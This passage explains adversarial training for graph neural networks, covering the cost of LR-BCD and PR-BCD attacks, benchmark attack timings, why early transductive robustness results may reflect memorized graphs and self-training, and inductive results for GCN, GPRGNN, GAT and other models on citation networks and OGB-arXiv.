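Greedy selection can miss the best combination. If there were a fourth candidate, bd, with a value of 0.8, the attack would still accept ab first, reject ac and bd, and then accept cd, for a total of 1.3. Choosing ac and bd instead would give 1.6 within the same budgets. LR-BCD uses greedy selection anyway because it is fast. For a block of size b, the projection takes time proportional to b log b, because of the sorting, and memory proportional to b, provided b is at least as large as both the global budget and the number of nodes. Gosch and colleagues give the same orders of growth for PR-BCD.

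The usual local budget lets an attack change up to half of a node's edges, rounded down, so it is zero for a node with one edge. On OGB-arXiv, Gosch and colleagues set the limit to a quarter, so it is zero for every node with fewer than four edges. LR-BCD can't alter any of such a node's edges or add a false edge between it and another node. The model may still misclassify the node if the attack changes its neighbours' other edges.

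Local budgets weaken the attack, especially when the global budget is large. In Gosch and colleagues' inductive tests on Cora-ML, LR-BCD, which has local budgets, lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained GCN to 59.2% at a global budget of ε = 10% and 48.5% at ε = 25%. PR-BCD, which has only the global budget, lowered it to 57.4% and 38.0%. The weaker attack can still be better for training, because it doesn't replace whole neighbourhoods.

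### The cost of a training run

At its full length of 3,000 epochs, 10 of them without attacks, Gosch and colleagues' training loop involves these attacks of 20 steps each:

| | Attacks | Attack steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training graph | 3,000 − 10 = 2,990 | 2,990 × 20 = 59,800 |
| Validation graph | 2,990 | 59,800 |
| Total | 5,980 | 119,600 |

The same run has only 3,000 weight updates. Each attack step and each weight update needs one forward and one backward pass, so a normal epoch takes 41 forward and 41 backward passes instead of one of each.

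Early stopping usually makes the run much shorter. If the validation error is lowest at epoch 300, training ends at epoch 500, after 490 attacked training graphs and 9,800 attack steps on them. The run is shortest when the validation error is lowest at the first epoch with an attack, and it then stops after 201 attacked training graphs and 4,020 steps. The number of attacked training graphs can therefore vary almost 15-fold under the same recipe, depending on when the validation error stops falling.

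Counting passes also understates the computation required, because an attack step takes more arithmetic than a weight update. The model has to process every candidate in the block as a possible edge to compute its gradient. On Cora, a block of 500,000 candidates is about 90 times the number of real edges. The extra computation is relatively smaller on OGB-arXiv, where a block of 3 million is less than three times the number of real edges.

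Adversarial training is feasible on OGB-arXiv. Gosch and colleagues report that LR-BCD training needs less than 20 GB of memory and about 10 seconds per epoch, so a full run of 3,000 epochs takes a little over eight hours and the shortest possible run about 35 minutes. The values of 3 million candidate edges occupy 12 MB. Most of the remaining memory presumably holds the numbers that the model passes along real and candidate edges and must keep for the backward pass.

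LR-BCD's memory use of under 20 GB was measured, while the terabytes for PGD are extrapolated from the number of node pairs. The gap is still credible, because a single dense table for OGB-arXiv takes almost six times as much memory as the whole LR-BCD run.

Xu and colleagues' recipe needs fewer attacks but still takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each of its 1,000 updates requires 20 gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights. The total is 21,000, which is 105 times the 200 needed for their ordinary GCN. Methods that reuse one gradient for both the attack and the weight update reduce the computation, while graph transformers increase it because many of them compare every pair of nodes.

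### How fast are current attacks?

In their May 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues timed each single-node attack on 50 targets in Cora and PubMed, and separately measured the stages of an attack on OGB-arXiv. The table converts their results to seconds per target for a budget of one edge. These figures exclude the time needed to train the stand-in model on which the attacks compute their changes.

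| Attack | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGA | 0.007 | 0.27 | out of memory |
| SGA | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Nettack | 0.39 | 8.5 | 1,256 |
| PGD | 2.2 | 82 | out of memory |
| PR-BCD | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

FGA changes the edge with the largest gradient, and SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

PR-BCD is slower than PGD on Cora, where working in blocks saves little. PubMed has about 53 times as many node pairs as Cora. PGD takes 37 times as long there, while PR-BCD takes only 9% longer. On OGB-arXiv, PR-BCD takes 13 seconds per target, whereas Nettack takes about 21 minutes because it evaluates so many possible edges.

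The benchmark's memory figures for PGD probably leave out some of what the attack stores. They are about 418 MB on Cora and 415 MB on PubMed, but a single dense table for PubMed takes about 1.6 GB.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, October 2026) introduces a much faster attack called SepAttack. It changes only node features, not edges, and calculates the changes from a formula instead of searching for them. SepAttack treats the GCN as if it had no non-linear functions, which makes the effect of a feature change easy to calculate. For a single target, the formula multiplies how strongly each node influences the target by how much each feature narrows the gap between the true class and the runner-up. Both quantities follow directly from the graph and the trained weights, so the attack needs no gradients.

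In a comparison of feature attacks on Cora, SepAttack took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with about 370 milliseconds for Nettack and 154 seconds for IG-Attack, an older method that adds up gradients along a path. When each attack changed five of the target's own features, SepAttack succeeded on 23.0% of the targets, Nettack on 19.5% and IG-Attack on 13.0%. However, SepAttack can't supply false edges for adversarial training, and Mafi and colleagues leave an edge version to future work.

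### From attack times to training costs

Multiplying these times by the number of nodes is a poor way to estimate the computation needed for adversarial training. At 0.39 seconds per target, Nettack would need about 18 minutes to attack all 2,708 nodes in Cora once, and repeating this for 2,990 epochs would take 37 days. It would also produce 2,708 separate graphs. Combining their changes into one graph could alter up to half as many edges as Cora has, well over the training budget of 20%, and each change would come from a search that ignored the changes made for other targets. Gosch and colleagues mention an earlier defence that attacked the nodes one after another to build a graph with local budgets, and call this approach naive and computationally demanding.

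PR-BCD and LR-BCD can attack all the nodes together. They add up the errors of all the targets before the backward pass, so one gradient gives the effect of each candidate edge on the total. The time per step therefore hardly depends on the number of targets. On OGB-arXiv, a whole epoch of LR-BCD training takes about 10 seconds, while PR-BCD takes 13 seconds in the benchmark to attack a single node. The two experiments used different hardware and settings, so these times aren't directly comparable, but they show that the time per target can be a misleading guide to the time needed to attack many nodes together.

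Some of the fastest targeted attacks would also lose their advantage in training. SGA is fast because it searches only the target's surroundings, but if every node is a target, it has to search the whole graph. FGA computes one gradient for each edge it changes, which is fast for a budget of one. But a 20% budget on Cora allows about 1,090 changes, so a greedy attack would need about 1,090 gradients per attacked graph, whereas PR-BCD and LR-BCD use 20. Nettack also slows down as the budget grows. For 50 targets on Cora, Ngo and colleagues measured 19.7 seconds with one edge per target and 62.8 seconds with five, while PR-BCD took about 160 seconds in both cases.

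A fixed attacked graph needs only one attack, so that attack can use a much longer search. Gosch and colleagues' test version of PR-BCD takes 400 steps with changing blocks, then returns to the best state it found and takes another 100 steps without changing the block. Those 500 steps are less than 1% of the 59,800 that a full training run can use on its training graphs.

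## Were the early robustness gains real?

In 2019, adversarial training appeared to undo half or more of the damage an attack did to a GCN. But the tests were transductive, so the models had already trained on the clean test graph. Gosch and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can score perfectly on such a test without learning anything about attacks. They also found that most of the reported gain came from self-training.

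### The reported gains

Xu and colleagues (2019) measured error rates on 1,000 test nodes. Without adversarial training, a PGD attack on 5% of the edges raised the error rate by 9.8 percentage points on Cora and 7.1 on Citeseer. With adversarial training, the increases were 3.9 and 3.5 points.

They also varied the budgets. The table gives the error rates on Cora in per cent, with one row for each training budget:

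| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 5% | Attack at 10% | Attack at 15% | Attack at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| 5% | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| 10% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| 15% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| 20% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

At every attack budget, the model trained at that same budget did best, with a gain of about 6 to 7 points. The model trained at 5% had almost no advantage once the attacker could change 10% of the edges. Xu and colleagues recommended training at 10% because larger training budgets raised the error on the clean graph.

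*Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaced PGD with a faster greedy attack. At a budget of 5% on Cora, an ordinary GCN had an error rate of 25.8% under the greedy attack and 28.0% under PGD. Training on greedy attacks reduced these rates to 20.4% and 22.7%, and training on PGD attacks reduced them to 20.8% and 22.0%. The paper calls the test nodes "unseen", although only their labels were withheld during training.

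*Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022) reported much larger gains. Its method, SAT, keeps only the largest eigenvalues of the normalized adjacency matrix and their eigenvectors, which gives a simplified version of the graph. It then perturbs these numbers during training instead of changing edges. In the tests, an attack could change as many edges as the target node had. Accuracy on 1,000 targets in Cora, in per cent, was as follows:

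| Model | Under Nettack | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| GCN trained on PGD attacks | 10.1 | 45.2 |
| GCN on the simplified graph, without adversarial training | 67.1 | 55.4 |
| GCN trained with SAT | 69.5 | 69.6 |

Under Nettack, simplifying the graph accounts for nearly all of SAT's gain. Adversarial training may have added more under PGD. However, both attacks were computed on an ordinary GCN, so they didn't exploit any weakness specific to SAT.

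Gosch and colleagues list eight papers on adversarial training for GNNs, published between 2019 and 2022, including these three. All eight tested evasion attacks in the transductive setting.

### Perfect robustness from a stored graph

In a transductive evasion test, the attacker alters the graph the model trained on, and nothing else in the graph changes between training and testing. A defender can therefore save a copy of the training graph and run the model on that copy instead of the graph supplied at test time.

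To state this formally, let $f_\theta$ be any trained GNN, and let $f_\theta^{\text{mem}}$ be the same GNN with the stored copy added:

$$f_\theta^{\text{mem}}(\tilde{G}) = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)$$

The number of errors on the test nodes, without and with an attack, is

$$E_{\text{clean}}(f) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\left(f(G)_i, y_i\right), \qquad E_{\text{adv}}(f) = \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\left(f(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\right)$$

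where $\ell_{0/1}$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Gosch and colleagues prove two propositions about these errors.

**Proposition 1.** For any GNN $f_\theta$,

$$E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) = E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta^{\text{mem}}) = E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta^{\text{mem}})$$

The first equality holds because both models make the same predictions on the clean graph. The second holds because $f_\theta^{\text{mem}}$ makes those predictions on every attacked graph too, so the worst attack causes no extra errors.

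In Xu and colleagues' test on Cora, the ordinary GCN misclassified about 182 of the 1,000 test nodes on the clean graph and 280 under attack. Adversarial training reduced the number misclassified under attack to 220. If the ordinary GCN were run on a stored copy of the clean graph, it would misclassify about 182 no matter how an attacker changed the edges.

**Proposition 2.** Suppose the weights $\theta^*$ minimize the clean error and the attacker is allowed to leave the graph unchanged. Then

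$$E_{\text{adv}}(f_{\theta^*}^{\text{mem}}) = \min_\theta E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta^{\text{mem}}) \leq \min_\theta E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

In other words, the best ordinary model with a stored graph does at least as well under attack as the best model that adversarial training could possibly find. The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so the worst case has at least as many errors as the clean graph. This gives $E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) \leq E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for every θ, and therefore $\min_\theta E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta) \leq \min_\theta E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.
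2. By Proposition 1, $E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta^{\text{mem}}) = E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)$ for every θ. The weights $\theta^*$ minimize the right-hand side, so they also minimize the left-hand side. This proves the equality in Proposition 2.
3. The minimum in step 2 equals $\min_\theta E_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)$, which by step 1 is at most $\min_\theta E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$. This proves the inequality.

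Nobody can find $\theta^*$ without the test labels, but the practical objection doesn't depend on finding it, because Proposition 1 holds for any weights, including those from ordinary training.

The propositions fail in the inductive setting because the stored graph doesn't contain the new nodes. Gosch and colleagues define the inductive error as an average over the graphs that could arise after training, and one stored graph can't supply the right predictions for all of them.

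Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvA* that even in an inductive test, a defender with a stored copy of the training graph can undo part of an attack by reversing any edge changes between training nodes. In Gosch and colleagues' inductive split of Cora, about 70% of all node pairs consist of two training nodes. For this reason, EvA, an attack that searches for edge changes with a genetic algorithm, considers only changes that involve at least one target node.

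### Which part of the training helped?

The propositions describe a model with a copy of the graph added by hand. Xu and colleagues didn't build such a model, so an experiment is needed to determine whether their gains came from adversarial training.

According to Gosch and colleagues, both the 2019 and the 2020 method used self-training. The adversarially trained GCN therefore differed from the ordinary one in two ways: it trained on attacked graphs, and it learned from pseudo-labels. To separate the two effects, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways, using PGD attacks on 10% of the edges wherever the training was adversarial:

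| Training | Robust accuracy on Cora |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | the baseline |
| Adversarial training only | no clear gain, and sometimes a loss |
| Self-training only | most of the total gain |
| Both | slightly better than self-training only |

The pattern was similar with other GNN designs, with a training budget of 5% and on Citeseer.

The loss from adversarial training alone may be due to the small number of labels, though this is untested. Without pseudo-labels, only errors at the 140 labelled nodes count, so the attack can concentrate its changes around them. If the budget is 10% of the edges in Cora, the attack can make more than 500 changes, or between three and four per labelled node. Since the average node has about four edges, the attack could replace most of the neighbourhoods the model is supposed to learn from.

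### How pseudo-labels leak the clean graph

Self-training lets a model memorize the clean graph without storing its edges. The first model's pseudo-labels come from the clean graph, so they reflect each test node's true neighbours. The second model can learn from them which features go with which label and ignore the edges. The same nodes appear at test time, and the attack leaves their features unchanged, so false edges do no harm.

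In the earlier averaging example, a node's misleading features gave it a score of −0.5, while its neighbours all scored +1. Putting all the weight on the node's own score meant that false edges could not affect its prediction, but it also put the node in the wrong class. Self-training can remove this trade-off. The first model uses the true neighbours to label the node positive, and the second model can then learn to give those features a positive score. If it does, it can classify the node correctly without using the neighbours, so changed edges cannot affect the prediction.

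A GCN can't easily exploit this, because its neighbour weights are fixed and its sum always includes neighbours connected by false edges. GPRGNN can exploit it because its diffusion is learnable. It first computes scores from each node's features, then combines the scores of nodes up to ten steps away, using a trained weight for each distance. If all the weight is on distance zero, the edges have no effect.

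Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with self-training and PGD attacks at ε = 100%, so each attack could change as many edges as the graph has. They then tested it at the same budget with several attacks, including FGSM, which changes one edge at a time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean | PGD | PR-BCD | GR-BCD | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
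| Cora-ML | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

None of these attacks lowered the accuracy by more than 1.4 points. A GCN trained the same way on Cora lost accuracy rapidly as the attack budget grew.

Gosch and colleagues conclude that GPRGNN had memorized the pseudo-labels and come to behave like a network that uses only the features. The accuracy on Cora supports this. A features-only network trained on the labelled nodes averaged 58.2% in Shchur and colleagues' tests, whereas GPRGNN kept almost 82% even when the attacker had changed as many edges as the graph contained. The extra 24 points or so can't have come from the altered edges, and probably came from the pseudo-labels, which the first model had computed using the clean edges.

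### How far the objection reaches

The objection undermines the early results as evidence of generalization. A low error rate under attack in a transductive test could mean that the model has learned to discount false edges, or that it has memorized the answers for the particular nodes it was tested on. Only the first would help it classify a paper added to the archive after training.

It doesn't follow that Xu and colleagues' GCN had memorized the graph. A model that had memorized it would have had an error rate of about 18% at every attack budget, but theirs reached 33.5% when they trained and attacked it at a budget of 20%. The main evidence against the 2019 gains is therefore the four-way comparison, in which adversarial training still added a small benefit to self-training.

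Self-training also improves robustness on nodes that were absent during training, so leaked test nodes don't explain all of its benefit. This result supports using self-training, but it gives little evidence about the value of training on attacked graphs.

The objection also doesn't undermine the attacks. PGD substantially damaged ordinary GCNs in the transductive tests, even though those models had trained on the clean graph. Transductive tests of poisoning attacks also remain valid, because the model trains on the altered graph and has no clean version to memorize.

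Gosch and colleagues note that other researchers had raised similar concerns beyond adversarial training, about attacks that insert new nodes and about methods for certifying robustness.

### When the graph really is fixed

Some real tasks are transductive. For example, a library may want subject labels for an archive that will never gain new papers. If the library has a clean copy of the graph, it can run an ordinary model once and save the predicted labels (2,708 of them for Cora). Later changes to the edges can't affect the saved labels, so adversarial training provides no benefit.

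An evasion attack matters only if someone runs the model again on a graph that may have changed. People usually do this because some of the changes may be genuine. Gosch and colleagues likewise argue that robustness to evasion is most relevant when the data can change naturally.

Gosch and colleagues' definition of the inductive setting includes graphs whose nodes stay the same while their edges change. For example, a fraudster might buy an established account on a payment network and start sending money to accomplices. A model that relies on a stored graph would ignore the new links and continue to classify the account as honest. Ignoring new links would protect the model against false edges, but it would also prevent it from detecting the fraud.

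A stored graph is also only as reliable as its source data. If an attacker added false edges before training, the stored graph contains them.

### Tests since 2023

Researchers have only partly changed their practice. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite the objection and train on a part of the graph that excludes the validation and test nodes.

Yang and colleagues (also 2025) train on 60% of the nodes in Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, validate on 20% and test on 20%. They don't describe removing the test nodes from the training graph, so their robustness tests, which include PGD attacks on 5% of the edges, appear to be transductive. Their training objective doesn't use pseudo-labels, the main source of the leak, but the model still sees the test nodes' clean edges during training.

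In their 2026 benchmark of more than 453,000 experiments, Ngo and colleagues chose the transductive setting for both evasion and poisoning attacks. Comparing the two sets of results can reveal signs of memorization. If a defence owed its low error rate to the clean edges it had seen in training, the error rate should rise sharply after retraining on the altered graph. The rise was small for GNNGuard, a defence that reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes. With one changed edge per target on Cora, its error rate rose from 6.8% to 7.5% under Nettack and from 8.1% to 8.9% under PR-BCD.

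## How much does it help on unseen nodes, and which models benefit?

Adversarial training makes some models more robust on nodes absent from training, but the gain depends on the model. Gosch and colleagues tested it inductively on four citation networks, using LR-BCD attacks with a budget of ε = 25%. Training on attacked graphs added 1 to 4 points of accuracy to a self-trained GCN and 2 to 13 points to GPRGNN, a model with learnable diffusion. On OGB-arXiv, a much larger graph, GPRGNN gained little more than a point under LR-BCD and lost accuracy under PR-BCD.

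### Learnable diffusion

GPRGNN scores each node from its own features and then combines the scores of nodes up to K = 10 steps apart. If H contains the first scores, the prediction is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of neighbour weights that a GCN layer uses, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ once mixes each node's scores with those of its direct neighbours, and multiplying k times mixes in scores from nodes up to k steps away. The coefficients $\gamma_0$ to $\gamma_K$ are the trained weights for each distance.

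Several other models use the same sum with fixed coefficients. The only nonzero coefficient is $\gamma_0 = 1$ in a features-only network and $\gamma_1 = 1$ in a GCN layer. APPNP, a model based on Google's PageRank, covers ten steps and sets its coefficients by a formula. With the usual setting, $\gamma_0$ is 0.1 and each later coefficient is a tenth smaller than the one before, except the last, which is about 0.35. Training can't raise APPNP's $\gamma_0$ if attacks make neighbours less reliable.

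In the averaging example, the attacked node returned to the right class once its own score had enough weight. GPRGNN can learn to give a node's own score more weight by raising $\gamma_0$, but a GCN layer can't, because its $\gamma_0$ is fixed at zero. The layer's weight matrix can change the scores, but it transforms those of true and false neighbours in the same way. Gosch and colleagues concede that stacking several GCN layers might give similar flexibility, but the GCN in most of their tests has only two.

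GPRGNN's flexibility is also limited because all nodes share the same coefficients. The model can give less weight to all nodes at a given distance, but it can't discount one suspicious edge. A graph attention network (GAT) can discount a single edge because it computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the two nodes' data.

ChebNetII, the second model with learnable diffusion, builds its sum from Chebyshev polynomials:

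$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k w_k T_k(L) H\right), \qquad T_0 = I,\quad T_1 = L,\quad T_k = 2L\,T_{k-1} - T_{k-2}$$

L is the normalized adjacency matrix without self-edges, and the factors $w_k$ reduce the large oscillations that high-degree polynomials tend to have. Since $T_2 = 2L^2 - I$ and the later terms are also polynomials in L, the whole sum is a weighted sum of powers of L. Apart from the self-edges, ChebNetII and GPRGNN can therefore mix information from nodes at different distances in the same ways. If one gains more from adversarial training than the other, the difference must come mostly from how they train.

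### The inductive test

Gosch and colleagues averaged results over three random splits of each citation network. They combined self-training with attacks at a global budget of ε = 20%, then added the test nodes to the graph and attacked the trained model again, targeting those nodes. These attacks are adaptive because they use the gradients of the model under test.

The test sets are small. The experiments use only the largest connected part of each network. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025), which later repeated the design on Cora, reports that this part of Citeseer has 2,110 papers. The split uses 20 labelled nodes per class for training, 20 per class for validation and 10% of all nodes for testing. For Citeseer, that gives 120 labelled training nodes, 120 validation nodes, about 211 test nodes and some 1,660 unlabelled training nodes.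 Each test node therefore accounts for almost half a percentage point of accuracy. With 3,668 edges in the graph, a test budget of ε = 25% allows roughly 90 edge changes.

### Where the gain on Citeseer comes from

Under LR-BCD at ε = 25%, an ordinary GCN classified 45.3% of the test nodes correctly. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower other combinations of model and training scored, with standard errors. The last column shows results for models trained on LR-BCD attacks as well as pseudo-labels.

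| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0 | +9.2 ± 1.4 | +10.9 ± 2.1 |
| APPNP | +3.0 ± 1.2 | +8.7 ± 2.5 | +11.1 ± 1.9 |
| GAT | −15.9 ± 5.3 | −6.7 ± 3.6 | +8.4 ± 5.1 |
| ChebNetII | +10.4 ± 2.6 | +12.0 ± 1.1 | +16.4 ± 1.9 |
| GPRGNN | +5.5 ± 3.9 | +18.4 ± 4.2 | +24.8 ± 4.2 |

The best model, GPRGNN with both self-training and training on attacked graphs, reached 70.1%. Of its 24.8-point lead, 5.5 points come from the model's design, 12.9 from self-training and 6.4 from the attacked graphs. For the GCN, self-training accounts for 9.2 of the 10.9 points gained.

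Self-training likely helps because it raises the number of labels from 120 to almost 1,800. Some of the new labels are wrong, but the model trains on many more examples of how features and neighbours relate to a class. Pseudo-labels can't leak the test nodes here, because those nodes aren't in the training graph.

How much of the gain is credited to adversarial training and how much to self-training depends on which is added first. Gosch and colleagues report no inductive results for adversarial training without self-training on Citeseer and the other small citation networks, so we can't tell from these tests how much adversarial training alone would help there. In their transductive test on Cora, it gave no clear gain.

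The standard errors are large, and three splits are too few to estimate even those errors well. With three values, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors to either side, instead of the familiar two. GPRGNN's full lead over the ordinary GCN survives this, since 24.8 ± 18 is still well above zero. The 6.4 points from attacked graphs are less certain. If the errors of the two GPRGNN results were independent, the error of their difference would be

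$$\sqrt{4.2^2 + 4.2^2} \approx 5.9$$

or nearly as much as the difference itself. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because both models used the same splits and an easy split helps both. The GCN's gain of 1.7 points corresponds to three or four test nodes per split, which could easily be chance.

### Which models gain from attacked graphs?

The other citation networks make the result more convincing. The table shows what attacked graphs add to self-training, in percentage points, again for LR-BCD in training and at ε = 25% in the test:

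| Model | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | +1.7 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| APPNP | +2.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.9 |
| ChebNetII | +4.4 | −1.7 | +4.2 | not tested |
| GPRGNN | +6.4 | +2.4 | +8.9 | +12.9 |
| GAT | +15.1 | +15.3 | +27.7 | +12.2 |

Eighteen of the 19 differences are positive. Many are small, but a method with no effect would be unlikely to produce so many positive ones.

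GAT gains the most on three of the four networks, mainly because its accuracy starts so low. On Cora-ML, an ordinarily trained GAT had only 27.1% accuracy under this attack, compared with 48.5% for a GCN. Adversarial training raised GAT to 59.2% and GCN to 59.4%. GAT's learned neighbour weights seem to give an attacker an extra weakness, which adversarial training removes.

Gosch and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than a GCN, but their tables support this only when the test attack has local budgets. Under PR-BCD at ε = 25%, which has no local budgets, the better of the two adversarially trained GATs beat the better GCN by 8 to 14 points on all four networks.

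The contrast between GCN and GPRGNN is larger under PR-BCD. When this attack was used for both training and testing, training on attacked graphs changed the accuracy of a self-trained GCN by −1.7 to +2.4 points, while GPRGNN gained 5.5 to 18.0 points. The GCN result fits the idea that adversarial training has little to adjust when a model's filter is fixed.

But flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because ChebNetII can represent nearly the same mixtures of distances as GPRGNN and gained less on every network where both were tested. On Cora, ChebNetII's clean accuracy after LR-BCD training was 6.7 points lower than an ordinary GCN's, with a standard error of 9.6, which suggests that at least one of the three runs went badly. ChebNetII also trained with far more dropout (the random removal of data during training) than GPRGNN, and part of that dropout applied to the edges.

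GPRGNN's trained coefficients suggest that, after PR-BCD training, it relied mainly on each node's own data. The coefficients $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and those for odd distances were close to zero. Two steps can lead to a neighbour and back, so $\gamma_2$ partly weights a node's own data. After LR-BCD training, the model made more use of the graph.

### Results across six datasets

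The next table gives GPRGNN's accuracy in per cent under LR-BCD at ε = 25%, with an ordinary GCN for comparison:

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | Ordinary GPRGNN | Self-trained GPRGNN | Adversarially trained GPRGNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 52.8 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |
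| WikiCS | 35.4 | 49.7 | not reported | 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 15.8 | 28.4 | not reported | 33.8 |

The total lead over a GCN is 18 to 27 points in every case, but its source varies. On Cora, switching from a GCN to an ordinary GPRGNN already gives 13.8 points, and training on attacked graphs adds only 2.4. On PubMed, the switch gives 1.2 points and training on attacked graphs adds 12.9. Gosch and colleagues present their headline results by comparing an adversarially trained GPRGNN with an ordinary GCN, which hides how much each change contributes.

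On WikiCS, GPRGNN gained 13.1 points over ordinary training, but without a self-trained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this came from the attacked graphs. The gain was also much smaller under PR-BCD, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 54.1%. Articles in WikiCS have many links, so a local budget of half a node's edges still allows many changes, and a purely global attack can concentrate even more of them on the nodes it targets.

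The Squirrel results are harder to interpret. The 5.4-point rise under LR-BCD is about as large as the standard errors of the two results (5.1 and 3.7). Under PR-BCD, accuracy rose from 15.3% to 28.9%, but with a standard error of 9.1. An ordinary GCN fell to 6.9% in the same test, well below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five equal-sized classes. Even without an attack, no model in this comparison exceeded 42% on Squirrel, so there was little accuracy for adversarial training to preserve.

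Gosch and colleagues also generated artificial two-class networks in which nodes link mostly to the opposite class. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy on these from 59.6% to 67.0% under LR-BCD at ε = 25%. Together with the results on Squirrel, this suggests that the method doesn't depend on linked nodes sharing a class, although there is less evidence for this than for the gains on citation networks.

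### The effect on clean accuracy

Adversarial training cost GPRGNN little accuracy on clean graphs. The fair comparison is with a self-trained GPRGNN, since self-training can raise clean accuracy by itself:

| Training | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-training | 73.7 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 79.1 |
| Self-training and LR-BCD | 73.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Self-training and PR-BCD | 72.6 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 80.4 |

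LR-BCD training changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either direction. PR-BCD training lowered it by 1 to 3 points on three networks and raised it slightly on PubMed. Most of these differences are within the standard errors. On Squirrel, LR-BCD training lowered accuracy somewhat more, from 40.0% with ordinary training to 37.8%, but it did not lower accuracy on WikiCS.

This is a better trade-off than in the transductive tests of 2019, where training a GCN at ε = 20% raised its clean error rate on Cora by about 3 points. The models and attacks also differ, so the learning setting isn't necessarily the reason.

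Lee and Park argue that a conflict between clean and robust accuracy is built into adversarial training. They divide the nodes into those that an edge change can affect and those that none can reach. If λ is the share of unaffected nodes, the training loss is

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{loss on unaffected nodes}) + (1-\lambda) \cdot (\text{loss on affected nodes})$$

The first part rewards accuracy on the clean graph, and the second rewards accuracy on altered neighbourhoods. A larger budget affects more nodes and shifts weight to the second part. If an attack replaces most of a node's neighbourhood, the new neighbourhood may no longer be related to the node's label, in which case learning to connect the two does not help.

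The formula is correct but not very informative for GPRGNN. GPRGNN covers ten steps, so when a fifth of the edges are changed, the changes can reach almost every node in a small citation network. λ is then close to zero, yet clean accuracy barely falls. How much a change alters a node's inputs evidently matters more than whether it can reach the node. That would also explain why LR-BCD training, which caps the changes at each node, does somewhat less damage than PR-BCD training on three of the four networks.

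### OGB-arXiv

On their largest graph, Gosch and colleagues trained with a budget of 5% instead of 20%, and without self-training because every training node already has a label. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and training | Clean | LR-BCD 2% | LR-BCD 10% | PR-BCD 2% | PR-BCD 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPNP, ordinary | 70.6 | 58.3 | 48.4 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| APPNP, LR-BCD | 68.2 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
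| APPNP, PR-BCD | 68.2 | 59.8 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 71.9 | 60.7 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| GPRGNN, LR-BCD | 70.9 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| GPRGNN, PR-BCD | 70.3 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 59.6 | 44.4 |

On this graph, an attack that changes only 2% of the edges lowers an ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy by about 11 points, whether or not the attack has local budgets.

Training GPRGNN on LR-BCD improved its accuracy against LR-BCD by only 0.4 points at a test budget of 2% and 1.3 points at 5%. Against PR-BCD, it lowered accuracy at every budget tested, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Training on PR-BCD did more harm. Against the same attack, it lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 52.0% at the 5% budget used in training, and by almost 6 points at 10%. Both losses are larger than GPRGNN's standard errors, which are all below 1 point.

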